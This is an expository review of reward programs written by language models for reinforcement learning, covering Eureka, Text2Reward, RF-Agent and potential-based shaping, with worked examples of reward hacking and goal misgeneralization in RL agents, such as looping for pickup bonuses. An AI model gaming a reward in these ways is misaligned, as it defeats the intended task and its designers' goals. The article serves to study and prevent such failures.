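# Reward Code Written by Language Models: Can It Be Audited, and Do Its Shaping Terms Become Proxy Goals?

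## Rewards, shaping terms and proxy goals

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system, the agent, improves by trial and error. It receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. People have usually written this function by hand and find it difficult. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% thought their own designs sub-optimal. Eureka is one of several systems in which a large language model, an AI system that writes text and computer code on request, writes the reward function. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) present others. These systems produce a reward program, which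 is a reward function in readable code over named variables of the environment, such as the position of a robot's fingertips.

### Learning from reward

At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks its actions. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards with later ones marked down:

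G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of a reward's value remains for each step it is delayed. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a row of five cells and a reward of 1 for entering the cell at one end. With γ = 0, only the last step into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to step towards the goal sooner rather than later, because it can still get the full reward later. With γ = 0.9, a step towards the goal is worth 1 from the neighbouring cell, 0.9 from two cells away and 0.81 from three cells away, so the optimal policy takes the shortest path.

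### A key, a door and a goal

MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing agents, has a slightly larger task than the five-cell example. According to Farama's *Door Key*, the official description of the task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick things up and toggle the door. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps receives 0.55. An agent that picks up the key and opens the door but then runs out of time receives 0, the same as one that only turns on the spot.

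This reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only on success. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so it must complete the whole sequence in the right order by chance before it gets any reward. Until then, the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce. How much this matters depends on how likely random actions are to succeed. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on the task for 3,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. On a 5×5 grid, agents given only the sparse reward succeeded in 99.8% of their last hundred episodes. On an 8×8 grid, they succeeded in 2.3%. Adding rewards that the researchers had designed by hand raised this to 100%.

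Those extra rewards are shaping terms, which are parts of the reward that help learning or regulate behaviour but do not themselves specify the task. With enough of them, the reward becomes dense, meaning that it is nonzero at nearly every step. Shaping terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is, provably leave the optimal policies unchanged. Most shaping in practice does not have this form. As Wang and colleagues observe, it consists of bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 for picking up the key.

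A language model asked to shape the same task produces much the same thing. One program that Wang and colleagues print, which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at the first attempt, keeps the task reward and adds these terms:

- 0.2, once, for picking up the key
- 0.25, once, for opening the door
- 0.01 for each step spent holding the key
- a deduction of 0.02 per step late in an unfinished episode

Each line looks sensible on its own. The third turns out to be a mistake, for reasons that need a little arithmetic.

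### Programs, learned models and fitness scores

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning over long tasks, describes generating and using reward code as two steps. First, the language model takes a goal and some information about the environment and returns code. That code then takes a state and returns a reward. It runs at every step of training, possibly millions of times, without calling the model again.

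The main alternative is a learned reward model, a neural network trained to output a reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for hand-written functions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They then trained a network to predict these choices, treating the clip with the higher total predicted reward as the more likely choice. With about an hour of such comparisons, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to capture in a formula.

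A reward network and a reward program both return a number, but they differ in their inputs and in what a person can see of the calculation. Christiano and colleagues' network takes raw observations, such as video game frames, and actions, and its calculation is spread over unnamed weights. A reward program takes quantities that someone has already extracted and labelled, so, as Xie and colleagues put it, the reward "does not need to handle perception". Ma and colleagues print an example for a robot hand turning an object. Its inputs are the object's orientation, target orientation, spin and position, and the positions of the fingertips. It returns 0.5 times a rotation term, plus 0.3 times a distance term, minus 0.2 times a spin penalty, along with a list of the value of each.

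Ma and colleagues judge whether training worked with a fitness function, F, which is separate from both the program and the network and scores the finished policy. If A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from reward R, the design problem is to find the R that makes F(A(R)) as large as possible. In the key task, R would be the program with its four added terms, and F would be the share of episodes that end on the green square. F can be coarse because the agent doesn't have to learn from it step by step. On Eureka's two-handed manipulation tasks, it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. But F scores only the episodes that are run, and Eureka runs them in the same simulated environment in which the agent trained. Two policies that differ only in situations those episodes don't cover get the same fitness score.

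### Two routes to a wrong goal

In the program above, an agent that has picked up the key earns 0.01 per step even if it stands still. Wang and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so over a long episode this bonus adds up to nearly 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and is worth at most 1, so the bonus for standing still is about as large as the reward for reaching the goal. If the language model had written 0.02, standing still would have been worth nearly 2, against at most 1.25 for the door and the goal together, and the best policy under the program would have been to pick up the key and stand still. In a trial run of 500 episodes, the original program gave 29% success. After three rounds of revision, which removed the holding bonus and changed several other terms, a full-length run reached 99%.

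A reward function that ranks some behaviour wrongly is misspecified. Reward hacking, which some papers call specification gaming, occurs when an agent earns high reward from such a function while failing the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition, in which two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true values are 1 and 2. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists.

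That second case is unusual because it depends on a robot that either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. Read strictly, this makes nearly every shaped reward hackable. They acknowledge that their definition is deliberately strict, since it is enough for the two functions to rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders. Someone checking a reward program needs to know whether training is likely to arrive at such a reversal, and how bad the result would be.

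An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward program is correct. Suppose the reward is the plain sparse one and the door is locked in every training room. The agent learns to go to the key, then the door, then the goal. If it still goes to the key first in a room where the door is already open, it reaches the goal later. The program correctly gives it less reward than it would for walking there directly, so the fault is in what the policy learned. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy that did well in training competently pursues a different goal after a distribution shift (a difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards). Fetching the key is a proxy goal, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines as a goal that calls for similar behaviour to the true goal in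 most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

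*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a policy as having a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. This requires no inner representation or desire, so an agent can "want" keys in this sense without having either. The policy must, however, still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, so an agent that gets stuck in a corner has failed to generalize but has not acquired a new goal.

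The two routes can produce identical behaviour, but a footnote by Langosco and colleagues gives a way to tell them apart. Misspecified rewards lead to unintended behaviour that scores highly on the reward function, while misgeneralized goals lead to behaviour that scores poorly on it. One can therefore run the reward program on what the agent did in the new conditions and check the score. Under the sparse reward, the detour to the key lowers the score, which points to a misgeneralized goal. Under the program that pays 0.2 for the first key, the same detour raises the score, which points to a misspecified reward, unless the detour uses more than about a fifth of the allowed steps (ignoring discounting). Both problems can also occur together, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a badly specified goal can also generalize badly.

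The second route exists because the reward program normally stops running when training ends. Xie and colleagues trained policies in a simulator and then moved them, with minor calibration, to a real robot arm, where cameras and image software gave the policy estimates of the cubes' positions. The reward code was no longer used. Language to Rewards is an exception because it gives the reward to a planner that keeps recomputing the robot's movements while the robot moves. The reward therefore continues to guide the robot, and there is no trained policy that could have learned a different goal. Leaving the reward running would not by itself guide a trained policy in this way. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they swapped in a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed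 it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward.

Writing rewards as code might help with the first route, and this is much of its appeal. Xie and colleagues call learned reward models "not interpretable" and their own programs highly interpretable, and surveys such as *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeat the claim. But in Ma and colleagues' printed example, the spin penalty gets smaller as the object spins faster above a threshold speed. It is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to its maximum just above that, and falls to less than 1% of the maximum by a speed of 1.5. Readers can see this by working through the exponential, but they will miss it if they trust the variable's name, `angular_velocity_penalty`. Is reward code easier to audit than a learned reward model, and for which faults?

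Reading a reward program cannot show what a policy has learned from it. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents learn to be correlated with the intended goal in training, and often to be simpler or denser than it. A bonus for picking up a key has all of these properties by design. But their own agent learned to collect keys without ever being rewarded for one, so a shaping term is evidently not necessary for the effect. Does adding one make the policy more likely to pursue what the term rewards as its goal?

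## How language models write reward programs

Each shaping term in a reward program is either written by the language model or offered to it by a person as a ready-made part. The systems of 2023 differed mainly in how much they left to the model. Language to Rewards let it fill in the numbers of a reward that people had designed, while Text2Reward and Eureka let it write any code that would run. All three used OpenAI's GPT-4.

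### Filling in a fixed reward

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, by a team at Google DeepMind, uses two prompts to turn a user's instruction into reward code. Suppose a user tells a four-legged robot to stand upright on its back feet. The first prompt contains a form for GPT-4 to complete, with blanks for the height, tilt, speed and heading of the torso and optional lines for each foot. It also includes facts about the robot, such as the height of its torso when the robot stands on four feet (about 0.3 metres) and on two (about 0.65 metres). The second prompt contains the completed form and a short list of functions. GPT-4 then writes code that calls those functions, and it may not invent others.

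The calls fill in a reward whose form never changes:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each rᵢ is a residual, which measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ. For torso height h, the residual is h − ψ. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a penalty that is lowest when the residual is zero, and wᵢ is the weight of that penalty. According to the paper's main text, the model sets both the weights and the targets. But according to the appendix, the researchers chose the weights beforehand, and the model only set the targets or switched a term off by making its weight zero.

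In the appendix, the penalties are squared differences from the target values, and the default weights are 1.0 for height and 0.6 for pitch, the forward or backward tilt of the torso. A robot on all fours that should be upright gets a penalty of 1.0 × (0.3 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.12 for its height and 0.6 × (π/2)² ≈ 1.48 for its pitch. Both penalties fall to zero as it stands up.

The planner takes the place of a trained policy. It searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over the next stretch of time, sends the first action to the robot, and searches again from the new state. Because the robot moves at once, the user can watch and correct it. The team taught the simulated robot to moonwalk with four instructions. In the last one, they explained that a moonwalk means walking backwards while the feet swing as if walking forwards.

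A fixed form limits the mistakes the model can make, but it also puts shaping terms into the program by default. The form for a robot arm and hand requires a line naming the object the palm should approach. For the instruction "Turn on faucet", the full system produced one term for the distance from palm to handle and another for how far the faucet was open. The team also tested a version without the first prompt, in which GPT-4 wrote code directly from the instruction. The printed sample from this version has only the term for how far the faucet was open. For opening a drawer, this version often left out any reward for moving the hand to the drawer handle, and it failed. Moving the hand to the handle is not part of the instruction, but a planner that looks only a short way ahead may find no action that opens the drawer until the hand is already there.

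When the team moved to a real robot arm, they wrote one more term by hand to penalize high speeds of the gripper, the joints and the object. They added it because the planner had found movements in simulation that were too fast and dexterous for existing hardware.

### Writing the reward freely

In Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues give GPT-4 a description of the environment, written as Python classes that list the robot, the objects and their attributes. The prompt also contains the user's instruction, such as "push the chair to the marked position", and some helper functions that calculate distances and rotations. One version adds a worked example, which the system chooses by retrieving the most similar instruction from a library of earlier ones, along with its verified reward code. Xie and colleagues removed each task's own expert code from the library so that the model could not copy it.

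The system then runs the program, returns any error message to GPT-4, and repeats this until the program runs without errors. This step cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. It catches errors such as misspelled variables and mismatched matrix shapes, but not a program that rewards the wrong behavior.

Because the reward has no fixed form, it can change as the task proceeds. To stack one cube on another, the arm must reach the first cube, grasp it, place it on the second and let go. A program can reward the hand for moving closer to the first cube until the hand grasps it, and then reward bringing the two cubes closer together. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on the program. A person then watches videos of the result and writes a comment for the next prompt.

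These comments can supply details that the instruction left out. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a cabinet by the edge of the door instead of the handle. Either method satisfies the instruction, but using the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. They also told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, and when it lay the wrong way up, they corrected it with one sentence. On the cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first program came from a prompt with a retrieved example. The gain was smaller without the example, so the comments could not fully make up for a poor first draft. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, but they looked only at videos and learning curves, as a user who could not read code would.

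### Searching with a fitness score

Watching videos takes too long when a system tries dozens of programs, so Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, selects among them using a fitness score. Its prompt contains a task description and the part of the environment's source code that calculates the observations, but no worked examples from other tasks and no reward template.

GPT-4 writes 16 programs independently. Some crash, but the chance that all of them crash falls quickly as the number of programs grows, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Each working program is used to train one policy. The program whose policy has the highest fitness score F goes into the next prompt with a report on its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of it. A search lasts five rounds, so it tries up to 80 programs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, or up to 400 programs, and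 used the best search for their main results.

They call the training report reward reflection. F is one number, and a low value gives no hint of which part of the program was to blame. Each program must therefore return the value of every term separately, and the system records these values as training goes on. The report lists about ten readings for each term, along with the success score and the length of the episodes. The prompt then gives GPT-4 some rules of thumb:

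- If success stays near zero, rewrite the whole program.
- If a term hardly changes during training, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

To test whether the report helps, Ma and colleagues ran a version in which GPT-4 saw only F. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is the score of a policy trained on F itself and 1 is the score of a policy trained on the experts' reward. The average score over nine tasks in Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, fell by 28.6%, and it fell more on tasks with more variables. The per-term readings give GPT-4 information about learning that it cannot get from the environment's code. But GPT-4 cannot determine from them whether a term rewards the right thing, because they show only how much of the term the policy collected.

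### The results from 2023

Language to Rewards tested nine tasks for a four-legged robot and eight for a robot arm and hand, generating ten programs for each task and running each one 50 times. It reports that its system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements. The pass rates in its graphs are for the best of several programs, so a user who takes the first program should expect a lower pass rate.

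Xie and colleagues used generated reward programs to train policies on 17 manipulation tasks from two benchmarks. The programs matched or beat expert reward code on 13 of the tasks, in both final success and speed of learning. They also trained policies for six movements that had no expert reward code, including front and back flips for a one-legged robot. They watched 100 attempts at each movement and judged 94% to 100% successful.

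Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. According to the abstract, Eureka's rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of them, with an average improvement of 52%. In the results section, however, 24 is the number of tasks on which Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the experts, so some of these may be ties. Ma and colleagues also used Eureka's reward to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen in two stages. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then learned the spinning sequence. A policy that started directly on the spinning sequence could not complete one turn.

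The comparison with experts is biased in both directions. Ma and colleagues used learning-algorithm settings that other researchers had tuned for the expert rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also chose its program using the same F used in the final comparison, and an expert who wanted smooth or gentle movement as well as a high F would get no credit for the quality of the movement.

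Free-form code did better than the fixed form in both papers. Xie and colleagues adapted the Language to Rewards prompt to their own tasks and found that it worked on only two of the tasks from one benchmark. The prompt described each object by a single point, which is not enough for an object like an office chair. Ma and colleagues built their version of the fixed form partly from the experts' reward terms, but it still performed much worse than Eureka on the complex tasks. Neither comparison used the live planner that the fixed form was designed for.

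### Why the terms multiply

Reward reflection depends on separate terms, so Ma and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to return each one by name. Even so, the first program they print for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation has only one term, a reward for matching that orientation. It scored 9.29. The report showed that the term held steady while success rose. GPT-4 called the term "mostly adequate" but recommended "introducing another component", a penalty for fast spinning. The new program scored 10.43, even though this penalty shrinks at higher speeds, like the one described earlier.

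In the Humanoid example, the task is to make a simulated human figure run as fast as possible, and F is its forward speed. In the second round, GPT-4 dropped a term that had stayed at zero and wrote a program with two terms, the exponential of forward speed and the exponential of torso height. It included the height term to keep the figure upright. During training, the speed term rose from 1 to 204, while the height term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3.

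GPT-4 kept the posture term, although the rules of thumb allowed dropping it, and changed the scale of both the posture and speed terms. It also added a penalty on large actions to save energy. F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The program now had three terms, two of them for qualities that F does not measure.

The higher score is weak evidence that the energy term helped. GPT-4 had made three changes at once, and Eureka trains only one policy for each program during the search, so chance also affects the score. The change of scale alone could account for the gain. At the speed the figure had reached, rescaling cut the speed term from about 200 to about 3, much closer to the posture term, which was a little over 1. The flat posture curve could mean either that the term was badly written or that the figure was already upright and could not score higher.

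Eureka selects programs by F, which scores the policy and not the code, so a longer program isn't penalized. A useless term survives if its program's policy scores well. Revision does not always add terms, though. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues started the search from rewards that people had written. For a task with a kettle and a bucket, GPT-4 kept the three human terms and changed only their scale and form, and success rose from 11% to 91%. Eureka suggests that people are good at picking the relevant variables but worse at turning them into a reward.

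Comments from people can add terms even faster. Forward speed does not capture whether a gait looks natural, so Ma and colleagues repeated the Humanoid task without F. GPT-4 wrote one program per round, and a person described what was wrong with the resulting run. The printed exchange shows how the program grew:

| Round | Complaint about the previous round | Change to the program | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
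| 1 | (none) | Speed reward; penalties for energy use, joints at their limits and falling | 4 |
| 2 | The figure moves in squat jumps | Adds rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping | 7 |
| 3 | It walks like a duck, with a low torso | Adds a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height | 9 |
| 4 | It hops on one foot | Adds penalties for uneven use of the legs and fast rotation; loses both terms from round 3 | 9 |
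| 5 | The low-torso penalty has disappeared | Restores that penalty | 10 |

Most of these complaints describe a way of moving fast that the person had not thought to exclude, and GPT-4 responded by adding terms to the program. The program grew from four terms to ten, although the task did not change. In round 4, GPT-4 also removed two terms without being told to, and the person noticed one of the removals.

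Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who were not involved in the research two videos in random order, one of the figure trained from these comments and one of the best figure from the ordinary search with F. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a little slower. The study compares only one pair of policies, so it doesn't show how often written comments produce a better gait. It does show that the program with the highest fitness score can produce a gait that people like less.

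### Searching over parts of a program

Eureka keeps only the best program from the last round and discards the rest, including any good terms in them. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every program in a tree, where each branch leads from a program to its revisions. When choosing which branch to continue, the system favors those with high scores but also gives weight to those it has rarely tried. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is best known from programs that play board games. The language model also predicts how an expert would perform the task and rates how well each reward program fits that prediction. The rating matters most early on, when nearly every program scores close to zero.

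The model revises a program in one of five ways. It can:

- add, remove or restructure terms
- change the weights
- borrow terms from other high-scoring programs
- study the series of revisions that led to the current program
- write something with a different structure

Only the first option mentions removing a term. In a task where two hands swing a cup, the search first added a reward for the distance to the handles, then for steady rotation, and then for steady movement in a straight line.

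Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, letting each system write 80 reward programs per task. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00 on the scale where the expert reward scores 1. Opening a cabinet raises both averages considerably, because the expert reward succeeds only 11% of the time on that task and the scale magnifies any improvement. Without it, the averages are about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka. The choice of language model mattered more for Eureka, whose average on all seven tasks was only 0.63 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, below the expert reward, while RF-Agent's was 1.70.

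Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, go further and make the individual term the unit of search. Their system keeps a pool of named terms, which they call modules, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them:

R(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ · mₖ(s, a)

In each round, the language model can add a module, delete one, repair its code, or replace both its code and the description of its purpose. The system tries several versions of the pool of modules in parallel and combines the modules from those that score well. If every version scores too far below the earlier best, the system returns to the previous pool. This guards against what happened in round 4 of the Humanoid exchange, when a rewrite of the whole program dropped terms it should have kept.

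The weights combine the language model's assessment of each module with the correlation between the module's value and the success score over training, adjusted for delay. In Eureka's printed readings for the Humanoid, the unadjusted correlation with success is about 0.87 for the speed term and about −0.16 for the posture term. From these readings, the system would give the speed term a large share of the credit from correlation and the posture term little. Since the system builds the reward from a fixed number of top modules, it might drop the posture term altogether.

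This limits the program's growth, which Eureka does not do. But correlation is a poor guide to whether a term helped, because any quantity that increases as the policy improves will correlate with success, even if the policy would have increased it without a reward. Liu and colleagues report gains of 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation over strong earlier systems, across 17 tasks.

### Choosing without a fitness score

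All of these searches need F, but some tasks have no obvious formula for it. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent that would win races in a driving game "while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They replaced F with the judgment of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

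In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward programs, and the system trains agents on five of them. The prompt tells GPT-4o to build each program as a weighted sum of simpler components and to choose the weights. The vision-language model, GPT-4.1, then receives video and driving data from two agents at a time and picks the better agent. A statistical model turns the choices from all ten pairs of agents into a ranking. A person watches the top agent and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt with that agent's reward program.

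To check these choices, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents. The vision-language model agreed with them 74% of the time, and they agreed with each other 79% of the time. The model's agreement fell to 63% when it had only the video, without the data. Much of its skill in judging a race apparently came from the data, so the method may work less well where good measurements are not available.

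The benchmark was GT Sophy, an agent that drives better than the best human players and whose reward experts had refined over a long period. For the final evaluation, the researchers set limits on the time an agent could spend touching other cars or off the track. They based the limits on the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran the whole procedure ten times in each of three versions:

| Version | Agents within the limits | Agents that finished ahead of GT Sophy on average |
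|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One program per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Comments from a language model instead of a person | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The vision-language model chose between agents in both the first and third versions, so the difference between those versions comes from the human comments. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues removed the need for a formula, but they still need a person who can see when an agent is driving badly. Without such a person, seven of ten agents broke the limits, so a search that relies entirely on the judgment of AI models is not yet a reliable replacement for F.

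They also examined how much the generated programs differed by adjusting the weights of the others to match, as closely as possible, the rewards of one that had beaten GT Sophy. The average correlation with that program's rewards was then nearly 1. The programs had much the same components, and the weights largely determined which programs were good. GPT-4o had chosen those weights while writing the code, without a special tuning procedure.

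### Where the tests take place

Nearly all of these results, like Eureka's fitness scores, come from the environment in which the agent trained. The racing agents trained and raced on one track with one model of car. Eureka and RF-Agent test the final program by training new policies from different random starting points. This shows that the result did not depend on one lucky run, but the new policies still use the same simulator and task.

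A few experiments used real robots. Xie and colleagues' robot arm picked up and stacked cubes, the Language to Rewards arm pushed and grasped objects, and Ma and colleagues mention a preliminary test in which a robot hopped. The physics and sensors differed from the simulation, but the task and the layout of the scene stayed much the same. Such tests are more likely to reveal a policy that no longer works than one that works well towards a different goal, because nothing in the scene would make pursuing a proxy look different from pursuing the intended goal.

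Gao and colleagues report tests on "out-of-distribution" tasks, meaning tasks unfamiliar to the language model. They were concerned that GPT-4o-mini might have seen reward code for the standard tasks in its training data, so they invented two new tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. In one the robot lies on its back, and in the other it runs to a checkpoint and returns. RF-Agent scored 0.73 and 0.82 on these, against 0.64 and 0.52 for Eureka. For each task the system wrote a new reward program and trained a new policy on it, so no policy was tested on a task it hadn't trained for.

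## When an added term changes the best behaviour

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the mistake with a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually collects more than the 100 it would get for reaching the goal.

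### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards can never cause this. They give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential from one state to the next:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to their theorem, adding F to any task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment's dynamics. Φ can be any bounded function of the state, even one that is a poor guide to the task. The simplest case is a task that goes on indefinitely with γ below 1. If γ = 1, Klassen lists two further requirements: every policy must eventually reach an end state where no more reward is available, and Φ must be zero in that state.

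Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Add up the shaping rewards over the first T steps, discounting each one as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so the sum telescopes. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the last term vanishes. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best and the gaps between policies don't change. This is the exception in Skalse and colleagues' result on hackable rewards, where two reward functions rank all policies identically.

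Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the optimal policies for some combination of environment and task reward. Such a reward may still leave them unchanged in the environment at hand, but there is no guarantee that it will.

Their proof of the converse allows for any dynamics, including an agent that jumps between distant cells of a grid. Jenner and colleagues prove that ruling out such jumps usually does not make other kinds of term safe. Even if the designer knows that the task takes place on a grid and is unsure only about the walls, potential-based terms are still the only ones that are safe in every remaining case. Their proof assumes that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

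### When the episode ends

Most tasks that language models write rewards for end after a finite number of steps, so the potential Φ of the final state still counts towards the total reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the agent's total discounted reward over an episode of N steps. The agent's actions help determine the final state s_N, so this added amount can change which policy is best.

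In his example, one end state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with zero potential, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ. The agent prefers the unrewarded state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ solves the problem by setting Φ to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends because time has run out. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. If an agent passes through the same state in another episode without stopping there, the state keeps its ordinary potential. Omitting the shaping reward on the final step would not solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have the same misleading potentials.

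### A bonus for picking up the key

Consider a version of the key-and-door task in which the agent can drop the key again and there is no time limit. Let γ = 0.95, and let the goal pay 1 ten steps after the agent picks up the key. A reward program adds a bonus b for each pickup. An agent that picks up the key and drops it forever collects b on every second step:

b(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = b ÷ (1 − γ²) ≈ 10.26b

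An agent that goes on to the goal earns b + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ b + 0.599. Looping is better once 9.26b exceeds 0.599, or b exceeds about 0.065, so a bonus of about a fifteenth of the goal reward is enough to make the agent ignore the goal. Looping for a while and then finishing is never better than both alternatives, because its return always lies between theirs.

In the potential-based version, Φ is b while the agent holds the key and zero otherwise, including at the end of the episode. Picking up the key adds 0.95b to the reward. Dropping it one step later subtracts b, or 0.95b after discounting, so the loop adds nothing overall. If the agent instead carries the key to the goal, it loses 0.05b for each step it carries the key, then b when it reaches the goal. These losses also total 0.95b after discounting, which leaves only the 0.599 from the goal.

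With b = 0.2, the agent loses 0.01 of reward on each step it carries the key, whereas the Claude Haiku 4.5 program described earlier gave it 0.01 per step.

The table compares four ways of rewarding the pickup with b = 0.2, counting from the first pickup.

| Form of the bonus | Return from looping forever | Return from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every pickup | 2.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 for every pickup, −0.2 for every drop | 0.10 | 0.80 |
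| 0.2 for the first pickup only | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Potential-based | 0 | 0.60 |

The second row leaves out the factor γ, so the terms do not quite cancel, but looping is no longer a serious alternative to reaching the goal. The third row is the bonus Haiku actually wrote. It removes the incentive to loop, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a bonus the agent can collect only once can still change which route it prefers.

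Suppose the room also has an open passage through which the agent can reach the goal in 12 steps without the key. The route through the locked door takes 15 steps, and the agent picks up the key after 5. The open passage gives a return of 0.95¹² ≈ 0.540. The locked door gives 0.95¹⁵ + 0.95⁵b ≈ 0.463 + 0.774b, which is higher once b exceeds about 0.1. With b = 0.2, the best policy is to take the longer route and fetch a key the agent does not need. The potential-based version leaves the two routes at 0.540 and 0.463.

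### The terms that language models usually write

Reward programs mostly give reward for the level of some quantity, such as how close a hand is to an object or how upright a robot is, so an agent can collect reward by staying where it is. Potential-based shaping rewards improvement instead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two methods for humanoid locomotion and calls the level-based one direct reward shaping.

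A reward for closeness can therefore keep an agent from finishing, as the bonus for holding the key could in Haiku's program. If γ = 0.95 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an agent that receives more than 0.05 per step for standing next to the goal does better to stay there than to finish. A penalty for distance avoids this, but the agent then loses reward at every step. If the task also ends on failure, an agent that is far from the goal may do best to fail quickly.

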